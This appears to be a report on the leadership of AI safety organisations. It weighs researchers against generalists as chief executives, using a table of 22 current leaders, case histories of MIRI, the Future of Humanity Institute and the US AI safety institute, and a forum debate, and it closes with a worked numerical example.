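Several of the professionals thought employers would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. Such caution is understandable when one person makes up a tenth of the staff. But a long vacancy is harmful too, particularly for organisations that expect AI to transform the world within a few years.

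Employers may also be looking in too few places, which would make this more a recruitment problem than a shortage of talent. Zurek wrote in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that there were almost no pools of experienced field-builders outside the AI safety community, apart from people who had built effective altruism groups. When a reader questioned this, Zurek agreed that such people exist but saw no obvious way to reach them, since they share no job title or professional network. Another commenter objected that environmental, labour, religious and social justice movements have done this kind of work for decades, that the Sierra Club alone has chapters in every US state, and that many of these movements' networks are on LinkedIn.

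### The Generator Residency

Kairos and Constellation set up the Generator Residency to give generalists the context and track record that employers want. The first cohort of 27 people spent three months in Berkeley in the summer of 2026, working on projects with advice from experienced researchers and generalists.

*What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* (2026) describes some work that was close to the posts employers struggle to fill. One resident served as chief of staff to Jeff Alstott, the founder of a new organisation, and spent most of the time on recruitment. Another was chief of staff to the head of a team at Constellation and helped search for a chief executive. Joe Hajj interviewed more than ten AI safety managers and designed a course for new managers, who typically get no training.

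Other residents worked on hiring. Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton organised Lateral Workshop, a three-day event in September for experienced professionals considering a move into AI safety. Bryan Sukidi built Talent Commons, a shared directory where organisations can find applicants and trainees whom others have already assessed, if those people consent. If it works, it could help outsiders who have done well in one hiring round but know nobody at the next organisation.

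Kairos (2026) has since called the first cohort successful, when announcing that it had raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work. The announcement doesn't include figures for how many residents found jobs. The original goal was to place most job-seeking residents within 12 months of the end of the programme, so they have until August 2027. Kairos plans to continue the residency, and its advertisement on the Effective Altruism *Opportunities Board* for someone to head it puts that person in charge of each round "from recruiting through placement".

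Good placement figures would show that employers value people trained in this way, but not that the residency had relieved the shortage of senior managers. The residency is mainly meant to develop people early in their careers, and a capable 24-year-old can't yet run operations for a staff of 80. Kairos is also planning mid-career workshops, which may do more to fill senior posts in the short run.

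### Does a shortage show who should lead?

Hard-to-fill posts, like advertised ones, mostly reflect the skills an organisation lacks, so they are little evidence of what its leader needs to know. For example, a school may search for two years for a physics teacher without needing a physicist as its head.

The argument from scarcity also supports either side. If a shortage of operations staff were a reason to appoint a generalist as chief executive, the shortage that MATS found would be an equally good reason to appoint a senior researcher. Kairos and Constellation avoid this mistake by declining to make a strong claim about whether generalists or researchers have more impact, even though they call generalists the "binding constraint" on the field's growth.

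Most of the jobs that employers struggle to fill are for deputies. Kairos and Constellation list founders and leaders of organisations among the people in short supply, but give no separate figures for them. The evidence for a shortage of top leaders is therefore much weaker than for a shortage of people to work under them.

Employers who reject experienced managers usually say they doubt the candidates' knowledge of the field or their strategic judgement. Few complain that an applicant for a senior operations post has never published research. This counts against appointing a chief executive straight from another industry, at least in a small organisation, but not against appointing a generalist who has worked in AI safety for several years and understands the field's disagreements.

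A researcher in charge will need someone to run the organisation, and a generalist in charge of a research group will need someone who can judge the research. Both are hard to hire, so a board choosing between two good candidates should check which of these people it already has.

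## Who leads AI safety organisations now, and what happened when the kind of leader changed?

Former researchers run most technical AI safety groups, usually because they founded them. Policy, campaign and field-building groups have a wider mix of leaders. Few organisations have replaced one kind of leader with another. The best-documented changes coincided with shifts in strategy or politics that could explain the results just as well as the change of leader.

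### The people in charge

In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd named 16 organisations as the central examples of what successful founders in the field had built. The table covers all of them except Constellation, plus five policy and campaign groups and the British and American government institutes. Most entries are as of late 2025, and some of those posts may have changed hands since. The entries for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the US institute are as of 2026. "Mixed" means that a leader's career fits neither the definition of a researcher nor that of a generalist.

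| Organisation | Main activity | Top leader | Main earlier work | Founder? | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | Technical research | Buck Shlegeris | Software engineering, AI safety research | Yes | Research |
| METR | Technical research | Beth Barnes | AI safety research at OpenAI | Yes | Research |
| Transluce | Technical research | Jacob Steinhardt | Machine learning professor | Yes | Research |
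| Apollo Research | Technical research | Marius Hobbhahn | Machine learning research | Yes | Research |
| FAR.AI | Technical research | Adam Gleave | Machine learning research | Yes | Research |
| LawZero | Technical research | Yoshua Bengio, with a manager | Machine learning professor | Yes | Research |
| Center for AI Safety | Technical research | Dan Hendrycks | Machine learning research | Yes | Research |
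| Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) | Technical research | Dan Lahav | AI research at IBM | Yes | Research |
| Palisade Research | Technical research | Jeffrey Ladish | Information security | Yes | Mixed |
| Goodfire | Technical research | Eric Ho | Running a recruitment start-up | Yes | Generalist |
| GovAI | Policy | Ben Garfinkel | AI policy research | No | Research |
| MIRI | Policy and communications | Malo Bourgon | Operations at MIRI | No | Generalist |
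| Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Policy | Helen Toner (interim) | Policy research, strategy, grantmaking | Founding staff | Mixed |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Policy | Brad Carson | Politics, government, running a university | Yes | Generalist |
| ControlAI | Campaigning | Andrea Miotti | AI policy | Yes | Generalist |
| PauseAI US | Campaigning | Holly Elmore | Biology and animal welfare research | Yes | Research |
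| Future of Life Institute | Policy and campaigning | Anthony Aguirre | Physics professor | Yes | Research |
| BlueDot Impact | Field-building | Dewi Erwan | Running a student effective altruism group | Yes | Generalist |
| MATS | Field-building | Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith | Physics research and student organising (Kidd) | Joined early | Mixed |
| Horizon | Field-building | Remco Zwetsloot | AI policy research | Yes | Research |
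| UK AI Security Institute | Government | Adam Beaumont (interim) | Technology at the intelligence agency GCHQ | No | Mixed |
| US institute | Government | Arvind Raman (acting) | Engineering professor and dean | No | Research |

The totals by main activity are:

| Main activity | Researchers | Generalists | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research (10) | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Policy, campaigning and communications (7) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
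| Field-building (3) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Government (2) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Researchers lead 13 of the 22 organisations. The eight who run technical groups all came from AI research, while the other five studied public policy, physics, biology or engineering. Elmore's doctorate in biology doesn't make her an expert leader of a protest group, because she had not worked as a campaigner before she started one. If "researcher" meant only someone who had done technical work on AI, no policy, field-building or government body in the table would clearly have one in charge.

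This is not a random sample. Kidd was listing successes off the cuff, and he apologised to anyone he had missed. The five policy and campaign groups are simply well-known ones. The table leaves out organisations that collapsed, so we can't use it to tell whether researchers' organisations survive more often than generalists' do. Several classifications are also debatable. For instance, Ladish's security work was technical, and someone else might call it research.

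All ten heads of technical groups founded or co-founded their organisations, as did six of the other 12 leaders. The table is therefore good evidence of who starts technical AI safety groups, but almost no evidence of whom their boards would choose as a successor. The political scientist Allan Dafoe started GovAI, and Garfinkel, another policy researcher, now runs it.

More recently, the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation between AI systems and people, chose a generalist, Brigit Goebelbecker, as its first chief executive from October 2026. Goebelbecker had spent two years on strategy and delivery at the UK AI Security Institute while its staff grew from dozens to hundreds. The board evidently valued experience of rapid growth, and it also got someone who already knew the field well.

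### Why researchers run so many of them

Most technical groups probably have a researcher in charge because, as yams and colleagues found, these groups tend to form around one person's ideas. Barnes had a plan for testing AI models for dangerous abilities, and Shlegeris had research he wanted a team to do. Each had to set up an organisation to get staff and money, and somebody then had to run it. In cases like these, nobody compares the founder with other candidates for chief executive.

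There were also few non-researchers to choose from. Very rough figures from Kairos and Constellation suggest that researchers outnumber everyone else in AI safety by about ten to one, so even leaders chosen at random would mostly be researchers.

Kidd puts more weight on status. He traces the problem to effective altruism and the rationalist community, a movement concerned with reasoning well. Their founders were mostly academics and people who worked in technology companies without managing anyone. He writes that rationalists prize "wizard power", such as making an original research contribution, over "king power", such as recruiting and directing a large number of researchers.

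Kidd thinks that others in the field have reinforced this preference. Founders who appear on the 80,000 Hours podcast nearly always have research-heavy roles. Grantmakers have sometimes deliberately held back the growth of young organisations, which makes founding one less attractive to someone whose main talent is building. He also suspects that the people who worry most about AI disasters tend to be sceptical, cautious and drawn to theory, and that people with this temperament don't tend to launch companies.

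His examples of successful founders in research-heavy roles are Shlegeris, Barnes, Gleave, Hendrycks, Hobbhahn, Owain Evans, Garfinkel and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Six of the eight are top leaders in the table. Evans runs a research group that is not on Kidd's list, and Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI but others run it.

The list fits Kidd's explanation, but it would look the same if these people had simply been good researchers whose agendas needed staff. Kidd described the essay as "hot takes" with less support than he would like. People also disagree about the status, and some in AI safety think leadership and strategy carry the most prestige. Status seems more useful for explaining why so few generalists start technical groups than why these researchers did.

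Entry programmes also favour researchers. In 2026 there were about 20 fellowships for research and seven for other kinds of work. The research fellowships are very selective, so the people who get in have a strong reason to stay in the field. Employers recognise the programmes and treat a place on one as a sign of commitment, even when hiring a manager. Organisations may therefore choose a leader who trained for research and never interview a better manager.

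This can't explain much of the table, though, because many of the leaders were working in AI safety before most of the fellowships existed. Hobbhahn, who took part in MATS before starting Apollo, is an exception. The programmes are more likely to affect who leads in five years. By then, a research fellow from 2026 may have managed a team and be the obvious internal candidate when a founder leaves.

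### MIRI

MIRI has changed its top leader more often than most AI safety groups, and its public record of those changes is unusually frank. It was founded in 2000 and was called the Singularity Institute for its first 12 years. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Tyler Emerson was executive director from 2004 to 2009. In those years the institute started an annual conference, moved to the San Francisco Bay Area and gained the investor Peter Thiel as a donor.

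Its management was poor. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the institute's ideas and the organisation itself at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He pointed to a theft of $118,803 in 2009, equivalent to 22% of that year's $541,080 budget. He also complained that the institute had no clear targets, published little for its size, and spent much of its time on blog posts and rationality training instead of the theory it considered vital.

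A competent finance manager would probably have prevented the theft, but Karnofsky's other complaints had little to do with management. He had found no clear answer to his main objections to the institute's view of AI, and few impressive people had endorsed it. He thought the staff believed, without good evidence, that they were more rational than other people. He also thought this belief made them too selective about whose criticism they took seriously.

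#### Luke Muehlhauser, 2011–2015

By the time Karnofsky's criticism appeared, the institute had a new executive director, Luke Muehlhauser. He had joined as an intern in April 2011, become a research fellow in September and taken over in November. He had no management experience and had been a research fellow for only two months, so he was neither a researcher nor a generalist under this report's definitions.

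By Muehlhauser's own account, the institute had no strategic plan when he arrived, a donor database that barely worked, and hardly any direct management of staff. Within months it had a board-approved plan, monthly progress reports and proper tracking of large expenses, and three or four people regularly checked the bank accounts. Muehlhauser read what experts advised, asked people who had already solved the problem, and did what they said. Much of the advice came from a beginner's guide to running nonprofits.

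Some of the credit belongs to other people. Yudkowsky pointed out that an employee who joined in December 2009 had already given the institute a working board and monthly financial reports. He also thought the later improvements had depended on extra money. Muehlhauser replied that his predecessors had lacked the habit of asking for advice, and that most of the improvements had cost very little, which was surely true of at least the donor database and the staff meetings.

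Karnofsky had a generally positive impression of the new leadership but thought it was too new to judge. Readers who discussed this part of his essay in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique* noted that Muehlhauser had already agreed with most of the organisational complaints before they appeared. This makes the change of leader a more likely cause of the reforms than the outside criticism.

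By late 2013 MIRI's top leader, Muehlhauser, was mostly doing management. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said that Muehlhauser, Bourgon and a third colleague ran the administration and organised the workshops. Muehlhauser's list of his team's work included fundraising, outreach, the website, and small trials to see which kinds of research and outreach worked. Meanwhile, Paul Christiano was developing mathematics that had come out of a workshop the year before.

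Muehlhauser, who had repaired the organisation's management, left in 2015 to do research. In *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director* (2015), he said he was leaving because of his passion for research, and recalled that he had been reluctant to give up his research post when the board asked him to lead.

#### Nate Soares, 2015–2023

His successor was more clearly a researcher. Muehlhauser (2015), in *June 2015 Newsletter*, reported that the board had unanimously backed Nate Soares, who took over on 1 June. Soares had been an engineer at Google until MIRI hired him after a workshop in December 2013. Soares (2015), in *Introductions*, said he had written a dozen papers in a little over a year as a research fellow, half of them as the main author. Six of the papers set out MIRI's research agenda.

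Soares, a researcher, stayed in charge of MIRI but soon handed much of its day-to-day management to a generalist. In March 2016 MIRI promoted Bourgon from programme management analyst to chief operating officer and second-in-command, with responsibility for much of the hands-on work (MIRI, 2016).

The research went well at first. In 2016 MIRI published logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million the following year, partly because an outside expert thought highly of this work. Karnofsky, who had criticised MIRI in 2012, was by then helping to run Open Philanthropy. It became a major funder while a researcher led MIRI, though Muehlhauser's improvements to the organisation presumably helped.

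MIRI began its next research programme in 2017 and kept most of it private. At the end of 2020 Bourgon announced that it had largely failed, and that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it. A leader who couldn't judge the work might have taken longer to give it up. But Soares and Yudkowsky had also chosen the programme. Their research backgrounds didn't prevent that mistake, if it was one, though the problem may just have been too hard for anyone.

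#### Malo Bourgon, since 2023

In 2023 Bourgon replaced Soares as MIRI's top leader. He began on a trial basis in February, and MIRI confirmed him as chief executive in June. Soares became president. Bourgon had joined in 2012 soon after a master's degree in engineering, according to MIRI's *Malo Bourgon*, and had worked his way up through operations.

Soares described the change as largely "an enshrinement of the status quo", since Bourgon had been running MIRI day to day for years. He also admitted that morale had been low and that he had seen few hopeful ways forward. Public concern about AI had since opened up social and political possibilities, and he thought Bourgon would make better use of them.

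MIRI's work was changing at the same time. MIRI (2023) announced that broad public communication had replaced technical research as its top priority. It also appointed managers for research and for communications. MIRI promoted Bourgon, a generalist, as it moved towards work that relied less on a researcher's judgement, so his appointment does not show that a generalist can run a research institute.

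The researchers also kept a good deal of power. Soares stayed on the board with a central role in strategy, and Yudkowsky became its chair because his views already carried so much weight. Soares, Yudkowsky and Bourgon disagreed about which technical research was promising, so the board gave each a separate budget for the work he preferred. MIRI thus trusted Bourgon, who had been there for 11 years, to choose research as well as pay for it.

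MIRI's new leadership arrangement was still in place in May 2026, when its *Team* page listed Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky in the leadership, along with the chief operating officer and chief financial officer appointed in 2023. The most visible result so far is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. In a job advertisement, MIRI called the book a success and promised "a year of ambitious experimentation" in 2026, with its work split mainly between communications and research on technical governance.

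The handover may have contributed to the attention MIRI gained, because Soares might have found it harder to write and promote a book while running an organisation. But the public was also far more interested in AI in 2025 than in 2020, so MIRI would very likely have gained attention under either leader. The episode suggests that an organisation can pass from a researcher to a generalist without much disruption when the generalist has been there for a decade and the researcher stays.

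### The Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and led it until it closed on 16 April 2024. He was its only leader, so the institute cannot show what happens when the kind of leader changes. It is still a useful case because it did outstanding research but failed as an organisation.

The institute started with three researchers and three years of funding, and grew to dozens of people studying threats to humanity's survival, including AI. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced a wide audience to the idea that very capable AI could be catastrophic. Dafoe's group, which became GovAI, also developed there. In 2018 Open Philanthropy promised the institute more than £13 million. Its troubles did not come from a lack of money or good researchers.

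The Future of Humanity Institute's problems came from its relationship with Oxford University. The institute was part of the Faculty of Philosophy, which had to approve its appointments and spending. Anders Sandberg, who spent most of his career there and wrote its final report, described a fast, flexible group gradually stifled by slow procedures. After the funder and the university had approved one small grant, it still took 308 emails to get the money into an account the institute could use. In 2020 the faculty barred the institute from raising money or hiring. In late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

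Sandberg blamed the institute as well as the faculty. He thought the institute had put too little effort into university politics and into getting on with the people around it. It had also outgrown its informal way of working. A growing group has to replace informal habits with a proper structure, without becoming bureaucratic or leaving every decision to one person, and Sandberg thought the institute had partly failed to do this. He remarked that managers outside universities know this lesson well.

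An experienced manager might have done better on both counts. That would have meant attending faculty meetings, learning what the philosophers objected to and settling disputes early, and Bostrom's talents and interests lay elsewhere. The institute did employ capable organisers, including Snyder-Beattie, but it may have lacked one with enough authority to change how Bostrom and the faculty dealt with each other.

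It is doubtful that this would have saved the institute. GovAI began in the same place and was also led by researchers, but it left Oxford in 2021, became an independent nonprofit and survived. This is only one comparison, and the two groups differed in other ways, but it suggests that leaving the faculty mattered at least as much as the leader's background. A generalist might have seen the danger and moved the institute out in time, but GovAI's researchers did that for their own group.

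There may have been other reasons for the closure. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email from the 1990s, which brought the university unwelcome publicity. The hiring ban was already more than two years old, so the publicity can't have caused it, but it may have made the faculty less willing to lift the ban. The faculty has said little in public about its reasons, and most of the detail comes from the institute's people.

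Bostrom's reputation attracted many of the institute's researchers and much of its money. If an administrator had led it from the start, it might still be open but have produced much less. Giving Bostrom a powerful deputy would have carried less of that risk.

### The US government institute

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced AI models and develop standards for them. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government science agency. The people chosen to lead it have had very different careers.

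| Head | In post | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | February 2024 to February 2025 | Law, economic policy, operations at a start-up |
| Collin Burns | A few days in April 2026 | AI research at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Chris Fall | April to July 2026 | Running government science programmes |
| Arvind Raman (acting) | Since July 2026 | Engineering professor and dean |

The table leaves out the 14 months between Kelly and Burns.

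#### A generalist with technical deputies

Kelly was a generalist. NIST's *Elizabeth Kelly* (2024) lists a law degree, work on financial regulation and technology policy at the White House, and a job running operations at a financial start-up. She had also been one of the main people behind the domestic parts of President Biden's executive order on AI, so she knew the policy she had to carry out.

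The government had put a policy specialist in charge of the institute, but she did not have to judge the technical work alone. Her chief technology officer was Elham Tabassi, and the Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named Christiano, one of the best-known researchers in the field, as head of AI safety, the institute's central technical question.

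During Kelly's year in charge, the institute reached agreements that allowed it to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, and it worked with similar bodies abroad, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). One would hope a lawyer from the White House could negotiate with companies and foreign governments. But Kelly also had a president who supported the institute and companies that wanted to be seen cooperating, and a researcher with the same backing might have got the same agreements.

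#### From Burns to Fall

Kelly left in February 2025, two weeks into Donald Trump's second term. That June the administration turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) described as industry's main point of contact within the government. NIST had no confirmed head either, and its deputy director had been acting as director since returning to the agency in January 2025 (Commerce Department, *Craig Burkhardt*).

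The administration pushed out Burns, the one AI researcher chosen to lead the institute, after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*. He had worked at OpenAI and then, from December 2024, at Anthropic, which was in a legal dispute with the administration over military uses of its models. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a *Washington Post* report that the White House acted once it realised where he had worked.

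Accounts differ on whether Burns ever held the post. Mitchell (2026) wrote in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that Burns was still going through the hiring formalities when the Commerce Department chose Fall instead. Nobody objected to his ability, but his research career counted against him indirectly, because most people with recent experience of the most advanced models gained it at one of a handful of companies, and an administration may be at odds with any of them.

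Fall was an experienced leader of research organisations but had not made a career in AI research. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) lists senior posts at the Office of Naval Research, the Department of Energy and the White House science office, followed by three years as a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. The Commerce Department praised his "scientific leadership".

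Fall resigned in July after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted no reason, but a Commerce official told the site that the appointment had always been temporary and that Raman had been looking at candidates for several weeks. When the department announced Fall as "the next Director" in April, it did not say the appointment was temporary. The official's account may be true or just a polite way of describing a sudden departure.

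#### Orders from the White House

Fall's three months at the institute included a serious dispute over its role. On 2 June President Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to set up a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of advanced models. A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining the institute in. The *CAISI Letter* from Senator Budd's office (2026), dated 26 June, asked two White House officials to let the institute keep publishing its test results "to the extent possible".

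The senator, Ted Budd, cited two evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek as examples of the institute's useful work. The institute published the first in September 2025 and the second on 1 May 2026, barely a week after news of Fall's appointment, so Fall can't have had much to do with the second. The technical staff could evidently produce good work while the top post was changing hands, at least until they were told to stop publishing.

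Raman, an engineer from Purdue University, had become director of NIST on 30 June and took on the institute as well. His research covered subjects such as atomic force microscopy and human biomechanics. The Commerce Department expected to announce a permanent head within weeks, but Raman was still leading both organisations in September, according to ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026).

On 8 November the post was still vacant. The Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that the institute had stopped publishing its research and lost staff. It had also been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices.

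People disagree about whether that will do harm. Some critics fear that officials will alter or bury findings to please technology companies. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring the institute more influence and money. A better leader could defend the staff's independence or win them a larger budget. An acting head who also runs another agency will find it hard to spend much time on either.

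But the leaders' backgrounds explain very little of what happened. Kelly left after a change of president, Burns lost the job because of a former employer, and the reported order to stop publishing came from Fall's superiors. If the administration had kept Burns, he would have had the same small budget and answered to the same White House. Kelly's year was the only one in which a permanent head had both time and political support. It went reasonably well, with a generalist in charge and a leading researcher responsible for the science.

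## Does a research organisation need a researcher at its head?

A research group probably does best with a researcher in charge if that person's judgement shapes most of the work. The case is weaker for field-building groups, and weaker still for campaigns, whose leaders mainly need to understand politics and the public.

The fullest public debate on this question took place in November 2025, in the comments on Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* on the discussion forum LessWrong. Several commenters defended researchers as leaders, although Kidd had not asked for managers to replace them. In his replies, he specified which organisations he meant.

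### Research as the product

Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, sees no clear difference between founders and people who do research and write about it. He thinks any chief executive has to understand the field and form very good opinions about where it is heading. AI safety organisations are often trying to produce research, and talented staff are one of the main things they need for it. So he spends a lot of his time thinking about Redwood's research, which he finds no more surprising than Elon Musk talking to engineers about rockets.

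A researcher's judgement probably helps most in hiring. Anyone can check references and count publications, but it takes some research experience to notice that a candidate's impressive paper answered an unimportant question, or that a failed project was a good idea. A leader with research taste can also stop a weak project early. Kidd added that good research ideas attract funding and staff.

A generalist could leave these decisions to a research director, but would still have to choose the director. Outside advisers can help with that appointment, since it comes up only once every few years. They are less helpful when the director and a senior researcher disagree about whether to abandon a project that occupies half the staff, and the chief executive has to back one of them within a week.

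The comparison with Musk is not very good evidence. Kidd called him an outlier, and a rocket company finds out quickly when its engineers are wrong, because its rockets fail. Mistakes in a safety paper are less obvious, so the leader's own judgement matters more at Redwood than at a rocket company. Shlegeris's argument may therefore be stronger than the example he used to support it.

Shlegeris also admitted that he is more motivated to do original intellectual work than would be best for Redwood, and he thinks social pressures within AI safety probably lead him to make worse decisions. Researchers in charge may spend too much time on research because they enjoy it and others admire it, and a board would find it hard to tell this from diligence.

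Kidd mostly agreed with Shlegeris. He wrote that researchers should generally lead research start-ups, and that good researchers follow the field closely and ideally publish. He thought this became much harder once an organisation reached a certain size, though he did not want to discourage it. He said the leaders of large research nonprofits, such as the think tank RAND, tend to have spent some time in research, but usually not most of their careers. These examples support choosing a leader with first-hand experience of research more than they support choosing a career researcher. Someone who has been a manager for 20 years can have that experience.

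Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, thought founders needed experience of AI safety whatever kind of organisation they started, because they constantly had to decide what was best, often with no mentor to defer to. He was happy for someone with little expertise to team up with someone who had it, but he struggled to think of a successful organisation without at least one highly experienced co-founder.

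Another commenter asked whether Apollo Research had one. Someone suggested its chief operating officer, Chris Akin, who joined soon after it began, but a third person found no AI safety experience on his LinkedIn profile. Apollo may therefore be an exception to Nanda's rule, but it doesn't support the case for generalist founders, because Hobbhahn, who started it, was a researcher.

### Leading without market feedback

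Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, thinks the leader of an AI safety nonprofit needs a personal understanding of the problem, good enough to tell whether the work is helping. His reason is that a company that sells something useless runs out of customers, but a nonprofit can do useless work for years if its funders like it. He thinks people gain this understanding only by engaging with the field's central questions. He wants would-be founders to demonstrate it by writing in public, or else to spend a long time with a mentor who has it.

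Another commenter thought leaders without this understanding might be swayed by the groups that give them feedback. For AI safety nonprofits, these are mostly funders, the big AI companies and people in the San Francisco Bay Area, and they are closely connected. Someone who mainly wants to build a large organisation will probably drift towards whatever these groups favour. The commenter preferred "reluctant founders", researchers who start a team because they can't do all the necessary work themselves, and was most hopeful about people roughly 70% of the way from organisation-builder to reluctant founder.

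However, researchers depend on the same funders and presumably care at least as much about what other researchers think. Shlegeris, who made the remark about social pressures, has as much research experience as almost any chief executive in the field.

Habryka's examples were the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports effective altruism groups and conferences, and the community-building work of Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. He wrote that the centre had had no leader with research experience for many years, and that he very much wished this had been different. He thought Open Philanthropy's community-builders had understood AI too poorly to make good strategic decisions.

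Kidd knew less about the centre, but he did not immediately conclude that researchers should have run it. He pointed out that Open Philanthropy had employed some of the best researchers on these questions, including Joe Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, and that their work had clearly informed its grants. If both men are right, employing good researchers was not enough to give the community-building team a good strategy. In *podcast austin and oli on funding and incubating projects*, a 2026 conversation with Austin Chen, Habryka said that only the staff's habit of doing research and publishing their ideas had kept Open Philanthropy as a whole on course, and that they had stopped doing this.

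#### The dispute over MATS

Habryka thought the biggest problem at MATS was that almost nobody on its staff was a great researcher, which made the programme harder to steer. He also thought that the quality of the typical trainee had fallen over the last few rounds, and that half of the trainees could not really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival.

Kidd replied that MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in the summer of 2022 and only 4.3% in the summer of 2025, and that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores had improved. Habryka was unimpressed because he would also expect the acceptance rate to fall if more people were applying for the wrong reasons. He suspected that ratings had risen because more mentors now wanted little besides skill at machine learning. Kidd thought this was basically correct but considered it a good thing.

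A commenter who took part in the fourth and eighth rounds guessed that quality had fallen slightly, although the fourth had more very incompetent people. The commenter had met some trainees in the eighth round who had hardly thought about extinction, but believed most were very worried about it.

Kidd and Habryka disagreed about what makes a good trainee, and better data on coding scores would not have settled this. Their disagreement supports Habryka's claim that the field lacks clear feedback. It gives weaker support to the idea that a great researcher in charge would have fixed the problem, because the mentors who wanted those trainees were also researchers.

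Habryka doesn't think good research is enough to qualify someone to lead. He wrote that most of the MATS mentors whose research he considers good don't necessarily know what matters most for the field. He builds websites and runs a venue for a living, and counts himself among the field-builders. He wants a leader who has thought hard about AI risk and has opinions that other people can check. Many researchers wouldn't meet that standard, though a generalist who has written seriously about the problem might.

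#### Substitutes for a market

Organisations can create some feedback for themselves. Chen, who was starting a programme to help new software projects, told Habryka that businesses learn more from reality than most nonprofits because somebody has to pay them. He thought it was good that effective altruism's conferences had started charging for tickets. Habryka agreed that even a nonprofit should look for a customer or some other way to show that people value its work.

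But a paying customer may want the wrong thing. In the exchange with Kidd, Habryka had predicted that young founders would build training environments for AI models and sell them to the big AI companies, and he guessed that this would mostly make matters worse. Such a firm could be profitable and well managed, but its leader would need to know a good deal about how companies train their models to notice the problem.

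### What a researcher gives up

Kidd's main point against promoting researchers was that not every great researcher would be a great founder. In its first year, an organisation needs a board, contracts, basic policies and a way for people to keep track of one another's work. A researcher who takes this on may do it badly, and has less time for research that perhaps nobody else could do.

Habryka doubts leaders without research experience, but he is also critical of the field's management. He told Chen that almost every chief executive around him was improvising, and named Shlegeris and METR's Beth Barnes among those who didn't seem to understand the methods he admires, such as testing ideas quickly and cheaply with real users. This is only one person's opinion about a particular school of management. Kidd counts Redwood and METR among the field's most successful organisations, so either the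 methods matter less than Habryka thinks or both groups could have done even better.

80,000 Hours went further than Kidd when it called for more executives in January 2026. It said that people who had managed and expanded a team of 30 or more could make a big difference at a leading AI safety organisation, even without much direct experience of AI. Making a big difference at an organisation need not mean leading it, and hiring managers give conflicting accounts of how much such people would have to learn first.

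#### A worked example

A hypothetical example helps show when it matters that a researcher gives up research to lead. Suppose a team of N people produces N units of useful research a year. A researcher in charge would raise this by 30%, and a generalist by 20%. If the generalist gets the job, the researcher stays in research and produces another 3 units, as much as three average team members.

The organisation then produces 1.3N units under the researcher and 1.2N + 3 under the generalist. These are equal at 30 people, so the generalist is the better choice for a smaller team and the researcher for a larger one.

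This is the opposite of what Kidd said about size. It comes from assuming that the researcher is always ten percentage points better. Ten per cent of a large team's output is a lot of research, while taking one researcher away from the work still loses only 3 units.

The researcher's advantage may well shrink as the team grows. A chief executive with ten staff can read every draft and talk to everybody each week, but with 60 the job is mostly appointing managers, agreeing budgets and settling disputes, and somebody else reads the drafts. Suppose instead, then, that the researcher raises output by 50% with ten staff, and by one percentage point less for each extra person, while the generalist still raises it by 20% at any size.

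| Team size | Generalist leads | Researcher leads, constant 30% | Researcher leads, shrinking benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 13 | 15 |
| 20 | 27 | 26 | 28 |
| 30 | 39 | 39 | 39 |
| 40 | 51 | 52 | 48 |
| 60 | 75 | 78 | 60 |

If the benefit shrinks, the researcher is the better choice for an organisation of between ten and 30 people and the generalist is better above 30, which reverses the earlier result.

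Whether a researcher at the head becomes less valuable as the organisation grows depends on how they help. Advice on particular experiments reaches a smaller share of the staff as the team grows. But the choice of which problem the organisation should work on affects everyone, so a leader who is good at making it could be just as valuable with 60 staff as with 20. An organisation that is still looking for an agenda needs this more than one whose direction is settled.

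The result also depends on which researcher the board would promote. In the constant version, promoting someone who would otherwise produce 6 units is worthwhile only above 60 people, compared with ten for someone who would produce one unit. Promoting the best researcher therefore sacrifices the most research. A board might do better with a decent researcher who likes managing, if their judgement is nearly as good.

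Founders of very small groups rarely give up research altogether. If the researcher could lead and still do half of their own work, the break-even point would fall from 30 people to 15. Kidd thinks founders of research organisations should often lead papers themselves, which is much easier with five staff than with 50.

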